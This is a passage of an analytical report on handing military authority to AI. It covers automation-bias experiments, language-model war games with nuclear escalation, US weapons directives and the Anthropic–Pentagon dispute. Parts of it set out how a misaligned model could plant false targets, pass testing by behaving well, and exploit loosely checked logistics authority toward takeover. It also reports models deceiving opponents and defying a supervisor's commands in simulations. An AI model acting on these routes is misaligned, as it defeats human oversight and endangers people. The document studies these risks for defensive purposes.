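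An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two sources told CNN the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

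It is still unclear whether AI played any part. Investigators examined the possibility, and officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had built the target lists. But these sources were mostly anonymous and spoke within weeks of the strike, and some may have wanted to protect a program they valued. CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the strike. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on March 12 whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. The investigating officer submitted a report in April, but in a July 24 letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine was still asking for its release (Kaine 2026).

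The public evidence points mainly to old data and hurried officers. Maven may still have contributed indirectly, for example by ranking a list that already included the school. AI could also have prevented the strike. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a simple internet search would have turned up the school. But the search would have helped only if someone had asked for it and acted on the result.

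The error lasted about seven years, despite repeated reviews and written warnings. If a misaligned model secretly added a false target to the database, that entry would go through the same checks. Hundreds of false entries would be harder to hide, because a pattern among them could expose the model, but a few might be enough to start a crisis.

### Who chose the targets

According to every official account, Claude had no authority to fire, whether standing or case by case. People approved the strikes, and Anthropic's terms of use required humans to decide on military targets. The sceptics are right about formal authority in this war.

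David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI "supporting" the kill chain and AI "controlling" it. That distinction is harder to draw if officers rarely change a ranked list. No officer can read 179 data feeds, so Maven's selections may have shaped most of what its users saw. The selections probably had less influence for fixed sites such as bases, because analysts had studied those for years and could compare the software's suggestions with their own records. For a missile launcher that Maven had detected an hour earlier, they may have had no other information. Albergotti reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown and moving targets like this.

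Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September 16 congressional hearing warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. They could explain how people come to rely on machines, but none was a serving officer who could say how long Central Command's reviewers took.

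The Pentagon's actions suggest that it had come to depend on Claude. In March, during a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, it ordered its staff to remove the model within six months, but kept using it against Iran. Officers could presumably have stopped using it sooner in an emergency, but they were reluctant to give up a useful model during a war, even one that their department had declared a security risk.

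This type of software may soon do more than find targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco of CSET propose similar tools for resupplying artillery with ammunition and for planning air sorties, which now takes 72 hours. They think the main obstacle is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Such tools can also help carry out a decision by writing orders and sending them to units. This kind of routine authority over units and supplies may matter more for a takeover than faster targeting.

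Project Maven has also tried to move its image recognition onto drones so that they could find Chinese warships on their own. Manson reports that the software sometimes recognised a destroyer, but that engineers struggled to make it work on many kinds of drone. Some people told Manson that in a war with China the military might accept cruder software within a marked area of sea, assuming that civilian ships had left and everything still there was hostile. That would resemble the imaginary model in charge of a strait much more closely than anything reported from Iran.

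Secrecy makes it hard to measure Claude's actual authority. The Pentagon has not published how long people spent on each target, how many of the 13,000 targets came from AI rather than older lists, or how often officers rejected a suggestion. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser who now studies AI, said in March that he was "really not sure" how the military was using it in Iran. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still listing what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting. The rejection rate would probably be the most useful of the missing figures, though a low rate could mean either that officers had stopped checking or that the software was usually right. To tell these apart, the military could add a few known errors to the list and count how many the reviewers caught.

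## Experiments on human approval and on models as simulated commanders

In laboratory experiments, researchers have planted errors in a machine's advice to see how often people accept them. Other researchers run war games in which a language model replaces the human commander of an imaginary country in a crisis. The advice experiments can show whether human approval limits what a model does, and the war games give some idea of how a model would act without that limit.

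### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, for example by firing at a friendly aircraft because the software labelled it hostile. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software raised no alarm. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

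Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and practised on five pictures. Ten timed rounds followed:

1. The person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.
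2. A "team member" recommended an answer. This adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.
3. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.
4. The person kept the first answer or changed it.

The experiment had nine conditions. Eight combined two kinds of adviser, two levels of testing and two kinds of advice. In the ninth, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

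People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice depended on a score for their background in AI, which combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other factors held constant, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Newcomers are wary of AI, casual users trust it too easily, and people who know it well are better at judging when to check it.

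These differences are modest, and switching was often the right choice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct out of five practice rounds, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so much of this deference may have been reasonable.

### Cadets, soldiers and radiologists

Military training may make people harder to mislead. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials where the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians,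 after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% is probably much too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about the number of easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The advice would have been correct in roughly half of those, or 258, so the 229 recorded rejections would be nearly 90% of the trials with correct advice. That seems implausible. Cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, so in most of these trials the advice probably agreed with them and they had nothing to change.

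The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time, against 4.6%). Trusting ordinary software more after testing is sensible, but doing the same with AI would help a misaligned model that had behaved well during testing.

Serving personnel may be more sceptical still. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because both the subjects and the software were realistic.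 It also conflicts with the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza, perhaps because people in an experiment know that researchers are watching them and don't have a commander waiting for the next target.

Experts in another field did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

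Differences in study design may explain part of the gap between the radiologists and the cadets. The cadets had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer using a system like Maven often sees the software's suggestion first. The radiologists had also just seen the software be right ten times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Better models could therefore make human checking worse, which would help a misaligned model that waited before acting.

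Warnings about AI errors may not help much while people are using AI advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), volunteers sorted images by their proportions of dark and light cells. On images the AI got wrong, people without AI made errors 4% of the time, compared with 35% for people with AI and 32% for those who also had information about the AI's errors.

Most of these experiments used short recommendations, but a language model can also argue for its answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used a language model to help with diagnoses showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. Explanations may cause a similar problem in targeting. They made the Israeli personnel more willing to consider good advice, but a misaligned model would also write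 the explanations for its bad advice.

### What a given error rate means in a campaign

An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) separates two effects of AI on targeting. AI can change how people respond to a recommendation, and it can increase the number of targets and the speed of attacks. The experiments above measure only how people respond, but the number of bad strikes depends on both:

bad targets approved = targets reviewed × share that are wrong × share of wrong ones that reviewers accept.

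Suppose 5% of targets are wrong. At 342 targets a day, the average in the Iran war, reviewers would see 17 wrong ones. If they accepted errors at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, they would approve one or two of them. If they failed as often as the very experienced radiologists, they would approve about nine. At 5,000 targets a day, even reviewers as careful as the cadets would approve about 21 wrong targets.

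A second reviewer would help only if the two reviewers made different mistakes, and people who read the same screen may well make the same ones. The formula also holds only if errors are as easy to spot as those in the experiments, but a capable model trying to get a false target approved would choose one that looked convincing.

### Language models in charge of states

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models govern invented nations. The models could sign trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but they tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study with similar results from 12 newer models, including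 nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Such disobedience is more directly relevant to takeover than aggression is, because people can't revoke a model's authority if it ignores their orders.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a game about a conflict between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions, but on the others the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive they were depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to list actions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effects of a player's background. A model that imitates a whole staff may therefore lack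 the disagreements that help a real staff notice a mistake.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

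In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

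At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is based on three cases. Gemini chose full nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice escalated its lesser nuclear actions to full nuclear war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing.

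The models also differed in how they deceived each other. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but went further than announced once the crisis turned nuclear. Gemini was unpredictable throughout. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of them. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe under one time frame may be dangerous under another.

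These percentages are rough because they come from only 21 games. The deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have caused some of GPT-5.2's change. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### How far the set-up drives the results

In Payne's game, the side that acted more aggressively each turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model trying to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Real leaders also want to win, but they and their families would have to live in the country afterwards.

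Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie argue that we can learn about models from games between them, but very little about how people would behave in a crisis. This is a strong objection to using such games to study human wars, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to give a model authority, who needs to know how models behave.

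The harder problem for that purpose is that small changes to a game can change a model's answer. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, the rate was 40% with the English prompt, 93% when that prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, and 37% when the prompt instead told it to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from 30 runs. Five of the nine models recommended a launch most of the time in every language.

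The largest recent test produced much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. The rate averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of this difference may reflect real nuclear doctrine. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points, but had a clear effect on only three models.

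All three of these 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results show how much the format matters.

| Test | How often GPT-5.2 used or recommended nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: one choice from five options, no game to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne: long games without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent: last move of a board game, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

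The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. Even so, no single number in this table measures GPT-5.2's tendency to use nuclear weapons.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced the opposite advice. As a commentary in War on the Rocks points out, averaging many runs would reduce this randomness but not any bias that the runs share.

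### How the experiments bear on delegation

These studies give commanders reasons to withhold authority. A general would not keep a staff officer who recommended a nuclear threat in the morning and negotiations in the afternoon on the same facts. But armed forces could respond by looking for a model and a set of instructions that pass their tests, and then trusting that combination. A navy that had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's games without deadlines would have seen a cautious model, perhaps too cautious, and might not have learned that it behaves differently under a deadline until a real ultimatum was about to expire.

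The games are better evidence about the danger of accidental war than about the danger of takeover, because escalation in a game is not evidence that a model wants power. The models in Payne's games fought for the countries they were assigned, and they deceived opponents in a contest that allowed bluffing. None of the options let a model turn on its own government. A loyal model that was playing to win could score high for aggression, while a misaligned model might score low because a nuclear war would destroy the factories and power stations it would later need.

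Experiments on human approval are more relevant to takeover, but they don't favour either side. The cadets and the Israeli personnel did not simply accept the machine's recommendations, which counts against the idea that soldiers always defer to it. But cadets aren't trained targeting crews, and a 12-minute survey can't show how months of mostly good advice affect a crew's attention. Longer studies are possible. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 military cadets worked with either a human or a robot adviser for three months as part of a course.

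The Israeli result may also not apply to the decisions that would matter most. Personnel were most suspicious of AI when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The routine orders that could help a model prepare a takeover, such as sending fuel to a depot, kill nobody and might get much less scrutiny. An armed force could require careful human approval for every strike and still let officers approve thousands of a model's routine orders with little checking.

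## US law, doctrine and officers' resistance to ceding authority

Soldiers in experiments don't always defer to a machine, and serving officers have further reasons to keep decisions in human hands. This reluctance supports scepticism about a military AI takeover. American rules on autonomous weapons support it less than they seem to, because they are more permissive than many people think, including some Pentagon officials.

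### Why officers resist

The law of war places its duties on people. A commander must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A program can't be put on trial, but *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, lists the people who would still have to answer for an unlawful strike: the commander who ordered it, the monitor who could have stopped it, and those who designed and fielded the system. An officer who lets AI choose a target therefore has less control over the outcome but can still be blamed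 for it.

Officers in allied forces have the same worry. The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, published an essay on commanders who must answer for AI recommendations they can't fully check. The essay ends with five draft procedures that units could adapt, because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

Fear of blame can push officers toward automation as well as away from it. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort a missile in flight. But a captain who kept a ship's gun in manual mode would also face an inquiry if an enemy missile got through.

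Officers' career interests also matter. An officer who has spent twenty years flying fighters has little to gain from a force that needs fewer fighters, which may help explain why the Navy's strike drone became a tanker. Those interests could weaken as the services create career fields for robotics. Vincent reports that the team building Autonomous Warfare Command was to give the services direction on those fields by December 4.

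Many officers also distrust AI weapons, but distrust may not stop them from using one. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at American war colleges, which prepare them for senior posts. In a November 2023 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he reported that officers could approve the use of AI-enhanced weapons they did not trust, perhaps because a rival has them or because superiors expect results. This weakens the sceptics' argument that distrust will hold officers back. Officers' answers about hypothetical weapons are weak evidence of what they would approve as generals, but the finding fits the case of the artillery targeter who doubted Maven's software at first and ended up accepting target after target.

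Military opinion is also divided, as the Army War College essay by Hill and Gerras in favour of lethal AI shows.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 has a central requirement that weapons must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a military uses the weapon.

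The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, because deciding when to switch on a weapon is also a human judgement. A captain who sends a swarm into an area that holds only enemy warships, knowing what the swarm will attack and when it will stop, could satisfy the requirement without approving any individual target.

The directive also does not ban autonomous weapons. Lawfare explains that it neither prohibits nor permits any particular type, and only determines which ones need extra review before development. In Just Security's reading, the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but the Pentagon has never directly said so. Some of its projects could eventually produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

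People close to the Pentagon often describe the directive as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). *Losing the Loop*, published by the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's university, also wrongly says the directive requires human involvement in every engagement by an AI system.

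These misreadings may have made the US military more cautious. An engineer who thinks that autonomous weapons are illegal won't propose one, and a colonel who thinks a human must approve every shot will write procedures that require it. But this caution could disappear quickly, because a lawyer could easily correct the mistake by explaining what the directive says.

### Senior review and its gaps

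An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the acquisition chief replaces the research chief. At that second review, the three officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- operators can exercise appropriate judgement and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off;
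- tests covered realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to interfere;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct behaviour nobody intended;
- a monitoring system will catch changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause it to fail;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

Several of these checks would help against a misaligned model. Their main weakness is that they depend on the weapon misbehaving where somebody can see it, so a misaligned model that behaved well throughout testing would pass.

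The directive also fits some of the features that make delegated authority useful in a takeover better than others.

| Feature | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of effects | Reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets | How much the weapon could destroy if it turned on its owners |
| Duration | The weapon must finish within a time that fits the commander's intentions | Any maximum, so a commander may intend a month |
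| Forces under one model | Nothing specific | How many weapons may run the same software |
| Revocation | Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating functions | Whether the off-switch must work without the weapon's own software |
| Power to extend itself | A substantial change to algorithms, missions or targets needs a new review | What happens if the software makes the change during a mission |

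Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and drones are exempt from the senior review, as described in the section on air defence. So are all semi-autonomous weapons, in which software may find and rank targets, decide when to fire and guide the missile, as long as an operator chooses what to hit. Jammers and other non-lethal weapons that don't use physical force are also exempt if they act only against equipment.

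The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles, however autonomous they are. A model that broke into enemy networks or ran an army's unarmed supply trucks would need no approval under it. Leaving out supply trucks makes sense for a policy meant to prevent accidental shootings, but a misaligned model could use both hacking and control of supplies to help it take power.

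The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials involved in the two reviews. The Pentagon must still test the weapon, have lawyers examine it, and allow appropriate human judgement. But the directive doesn't define "urgent" and sets no time limit on a waiver, so weapons that enter service this way could stay there long after the emergency has passed.

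Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how well the review works. Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had ever triggered the full process before the 2023 revision (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). After the revision, the Pentagon would not say whether it had reviewed any weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). In June 2026, the Pentagon was still "largely unforthcoming" (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

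A decade without a full review could mean that officers didn't want autonomous weapons, that everything they wanted fitted an exemption, or that the review process was confusing. An interviewee told Breaking Defense that it had not been clear whom to talk to or how to start the process, and that the 2023 revision provided the missing procedures. If confusion was holding proposals back, clearer rules could lead to more autonomous weapons, even though the rules are no looser.

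### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how all the services choose and attack targets. It did not publish the text, and the public learned of the change from a Bloomberg report on June 25. The most quoted passage contrasts today's "human in the loop" systems with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

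Wondrasek quotes more of the doctrine than most accounts do, but the quoted words don't support Wondrasek's conclusion that it ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. An "action" could be a missile launch, but it could also be sending a drone to take a second look at a building or adding a site to a list of possible targets. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's report, says the doctrine envisages AI starting certain steps in the targeting process while a human supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets by themselves.

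The passage therefore seems to describe a possible future rather than grant authority to any system. Doctrine also can't repeal Directive 3000.09. If a model started a strike on a target no operator had picked, the weapon would count as autonomous and need the senior review unless exempt. The most likely way around the review is the one Bondar and Mande identified, in which officials treat orchestration software as planning software even though it picks the target.

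Other official documents give little sign that units have new instructions. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) announced a revised targeting publication on May 1 that incorporates changes from the joint doctrine. The newsletter's summary of that publication mentions new requirements on civilian harm but not AI, although its summary of a different publication does mention AI. The Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* says that AI's place in the Army's standard targeting method "remains underdeveloped in operational doctrine".

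The passage still matters because doctrine influences what officers learn, what they practise in exercises and what they ask industry to build. An officer who proposes a system that acts first and reports afterward can now cite an approved document. A representative of the Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the revision took several years of work, so it was not a hasty reaction to the Iran war.

The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and acknowledges that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but according to Wondrasek it offers no ethical guidelines for handling them. Such a warning alone will probably do little, since telling people about AI errors barely improved their performance in the image-sorting experiment described earlier.

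Changes to procedure look more promising. Wondrasek summarises proposals by Eli Talbert to slow down the irreversible steps. The analyst who finds a target and the commander who authorises the strike would have to be different people, the screen would hide the AI's confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgement, and the analyst would have to write a one-sentence reason. Hiding the score resembles the test that West Point cadets did fairly well on, in which they had to answer before seeing the machine's advice. But these checks take time, and the doctrine's stated reason for using AI is to "increase the tempo of operations".

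### The June memorandum and the missing update

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed on September 3. The White House gave only general instructions on the content. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that the systems respect the chain of command. It must also fit the rest of the memorandum, which mainly aims to speed up the use of AI.

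The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, so an AI general giving orders to soldiers would fit badly with it. A model that commands only drones might be compatible if a human officer stood above it. The memorandum also requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to what researchers mean by alignment. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a frontier model is steerable, so the effect of the requirement depends on how strong a proof officials ask for.

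The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. Wondrasek, writing five days after the deadline, was still analysing the 2023 text. The department may be late, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

The annual reviews that the memorandum orders are sensible, because the first version of the directive lasted about ten years with only small changes while AI changed enormously. But they also give each year's leadership a routine occasion to loosen the rules. A small change each year might attract little notice, even if ten of them added up to a large one.

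The memorandum also criticises dependence on single vendors and orders faster access to advanced models from several companies. If different forces used different models, a fault in one model would be less likely to affect them all. But the memorandum also calls for agencies to share AI technology across many missions where possible. An armed force could follow both instructions by buying several models but using the best one for nearly everything.

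### What Congress controls

One law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Another requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must also notify Congress when it waives a review that the directive requires. These duties make it harder for an administration to hide a policy change from the committees. They don't let Congress stop the change, and the public may learn nothing if the notice is classified.

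The law sets few direct limits on AI in targeting. Legal experts told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that AI's speed raises new questions about when and how often a human must take part.

The defence act for 2027 could add firmer limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for its draft, including the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons described earlier. The rules will take effect only if both houses pass a bill that includes them and it becomes law.

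Senator Ruben Gallego has pressed Hegseth about the risk that autonomous weapons will hit civilians or friendly troops, according to Wondrasek. Gallego told NOTUS that the country should think the matter through "before we just run head on into it". A senator's questions can embarrass the Pentagon, but Congress has much more power over it through funding. Craig Douglas Albert, whose proposals Wondrasek also describes, wants Congress to define meaningful human control in law and to fund military AI programmes only if the Pentagon shows that it complies. Congress could then suspend funding for a programme that broke the rules.

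This approach would work better for large programmes than for small changes. Congress can refuse to pay for ten thousand drones, but it would have much more trouble noticing that a unit had switched drones it already owned to a different mode, because the change might cost nothing and appear in no budget.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Companies that make frontier models can also try to limit how armed forces use them. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons, so a "lawful purpose" could include them.

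Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within about a day. But the Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war, which began that weekend. Anthropic's limits apparently did not interfere with that work, because people were still approving the targets.

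Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law. Neither ruling was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully. The legal battle was still going on in May, according to CNN.

Even if Anthropic won completely, suppliers would have limited power. A court can stop the government from punishing a company for its terms, but the Pentagon can still choose a supplier with less restrictive ones. A company's refusal would have more effect if every other leading company also refused, or if its model were so much better that the armed forces could not do without it.

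NSPM-11 weakened suppliers further. It orders agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or materially modify an AI system the military relies on unless the government knows and approves. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers, but the memorandum does not require them to report it to Congress.

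Generals have good reason to want this rule, because without it a manufacturer could switch off a weapon in the middle of a fight. The rule also closes off one way a company executive could seize power, which is through hidden control over weapons the company has sold. But it removes a possible safeguard against misaligned AI. If Anthropic or another developer discovered that a model in military use was deceiving its operators, the developer could warn the Pentagon but could not shut the model down on its own. The Pentagon would have to believe the warning and be willing to lose the system, perhaps during a war.

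### Whether resistance blocks delegation or slows it

Officers can delay a new weapon for years when it needs their signatures. They can ask for another round of testing, send the proposal back to the lawyers, or write requirements that no drone can meet. In peacetime, this resistance works well because delay does little visible harm.

War can lead officers to switch on an automatic mode they would leave off in peacetime, even if their views stay the same. Suppose the mode has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and cuts the chance of losing the ship in an attack from 30% to 5%. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 a day, leaving the mode on will save the ship about once in 400,000 days and cause a shootdown about once in 10,000, so a careful captain leaves it off. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 20, the mode saves the ship about once in 80 days,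 and the same captain switches it on. For a captain who considers the two disasters equally bad, switching it on becomes the better choice once the daily chance of attack passes 1 in 2,500.

The numbers are invented, but Patriot crews behaved this way when they switched on automatic mode in 1991. If officers' resistance depends on the level of danger, it can disappear in days, long before anyone rewrites a directive.

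Civilian leaders can also overrule reluctant officers or promote more willing ones. The executive branch controls almost every American limit described here. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive and has already changed its targeting doctrine without telling the public. Statutes are the strongest of these limits because only Congress can repeal them, but so far they mostly require reports.

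Officers' objections are also strongest where a machine would decide to kill. Few people build a career on scheduling fuel deliveries, and a court is unlikely to try a commander because software sent spare parts to the wrong depot, so officers may be glad to hand such work to AI. A model could therefore gain broad and lasting authority over supplies, unarmed vehicles and the movement of units while officers kept the decision to fire for themselves.

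Resistance is therefore much more likely to slow delegation than to block it. The delay could still be valuable. If officers hold out through ten years of peace, researchers will have that long to learn how to tell whether a model is misaligned before a navy puts one in charge of its drones. If a major war comes first, researchers may get almost no extra time, because a military may be able to give AI more authority just by changing a setting.

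## Chinese doctrine on AI in command

Americans who want to give military AI more authority often argue that China will do it first. We can partly check this claim against public Chinese writing, much of which appears in the *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its Central Military Commission. Lim (2026) notes in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that nothing appears there without official approval. The articles are therefore good evidence of the PLA's public position, but not of its officers' private views.

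### Intelligentized warfare

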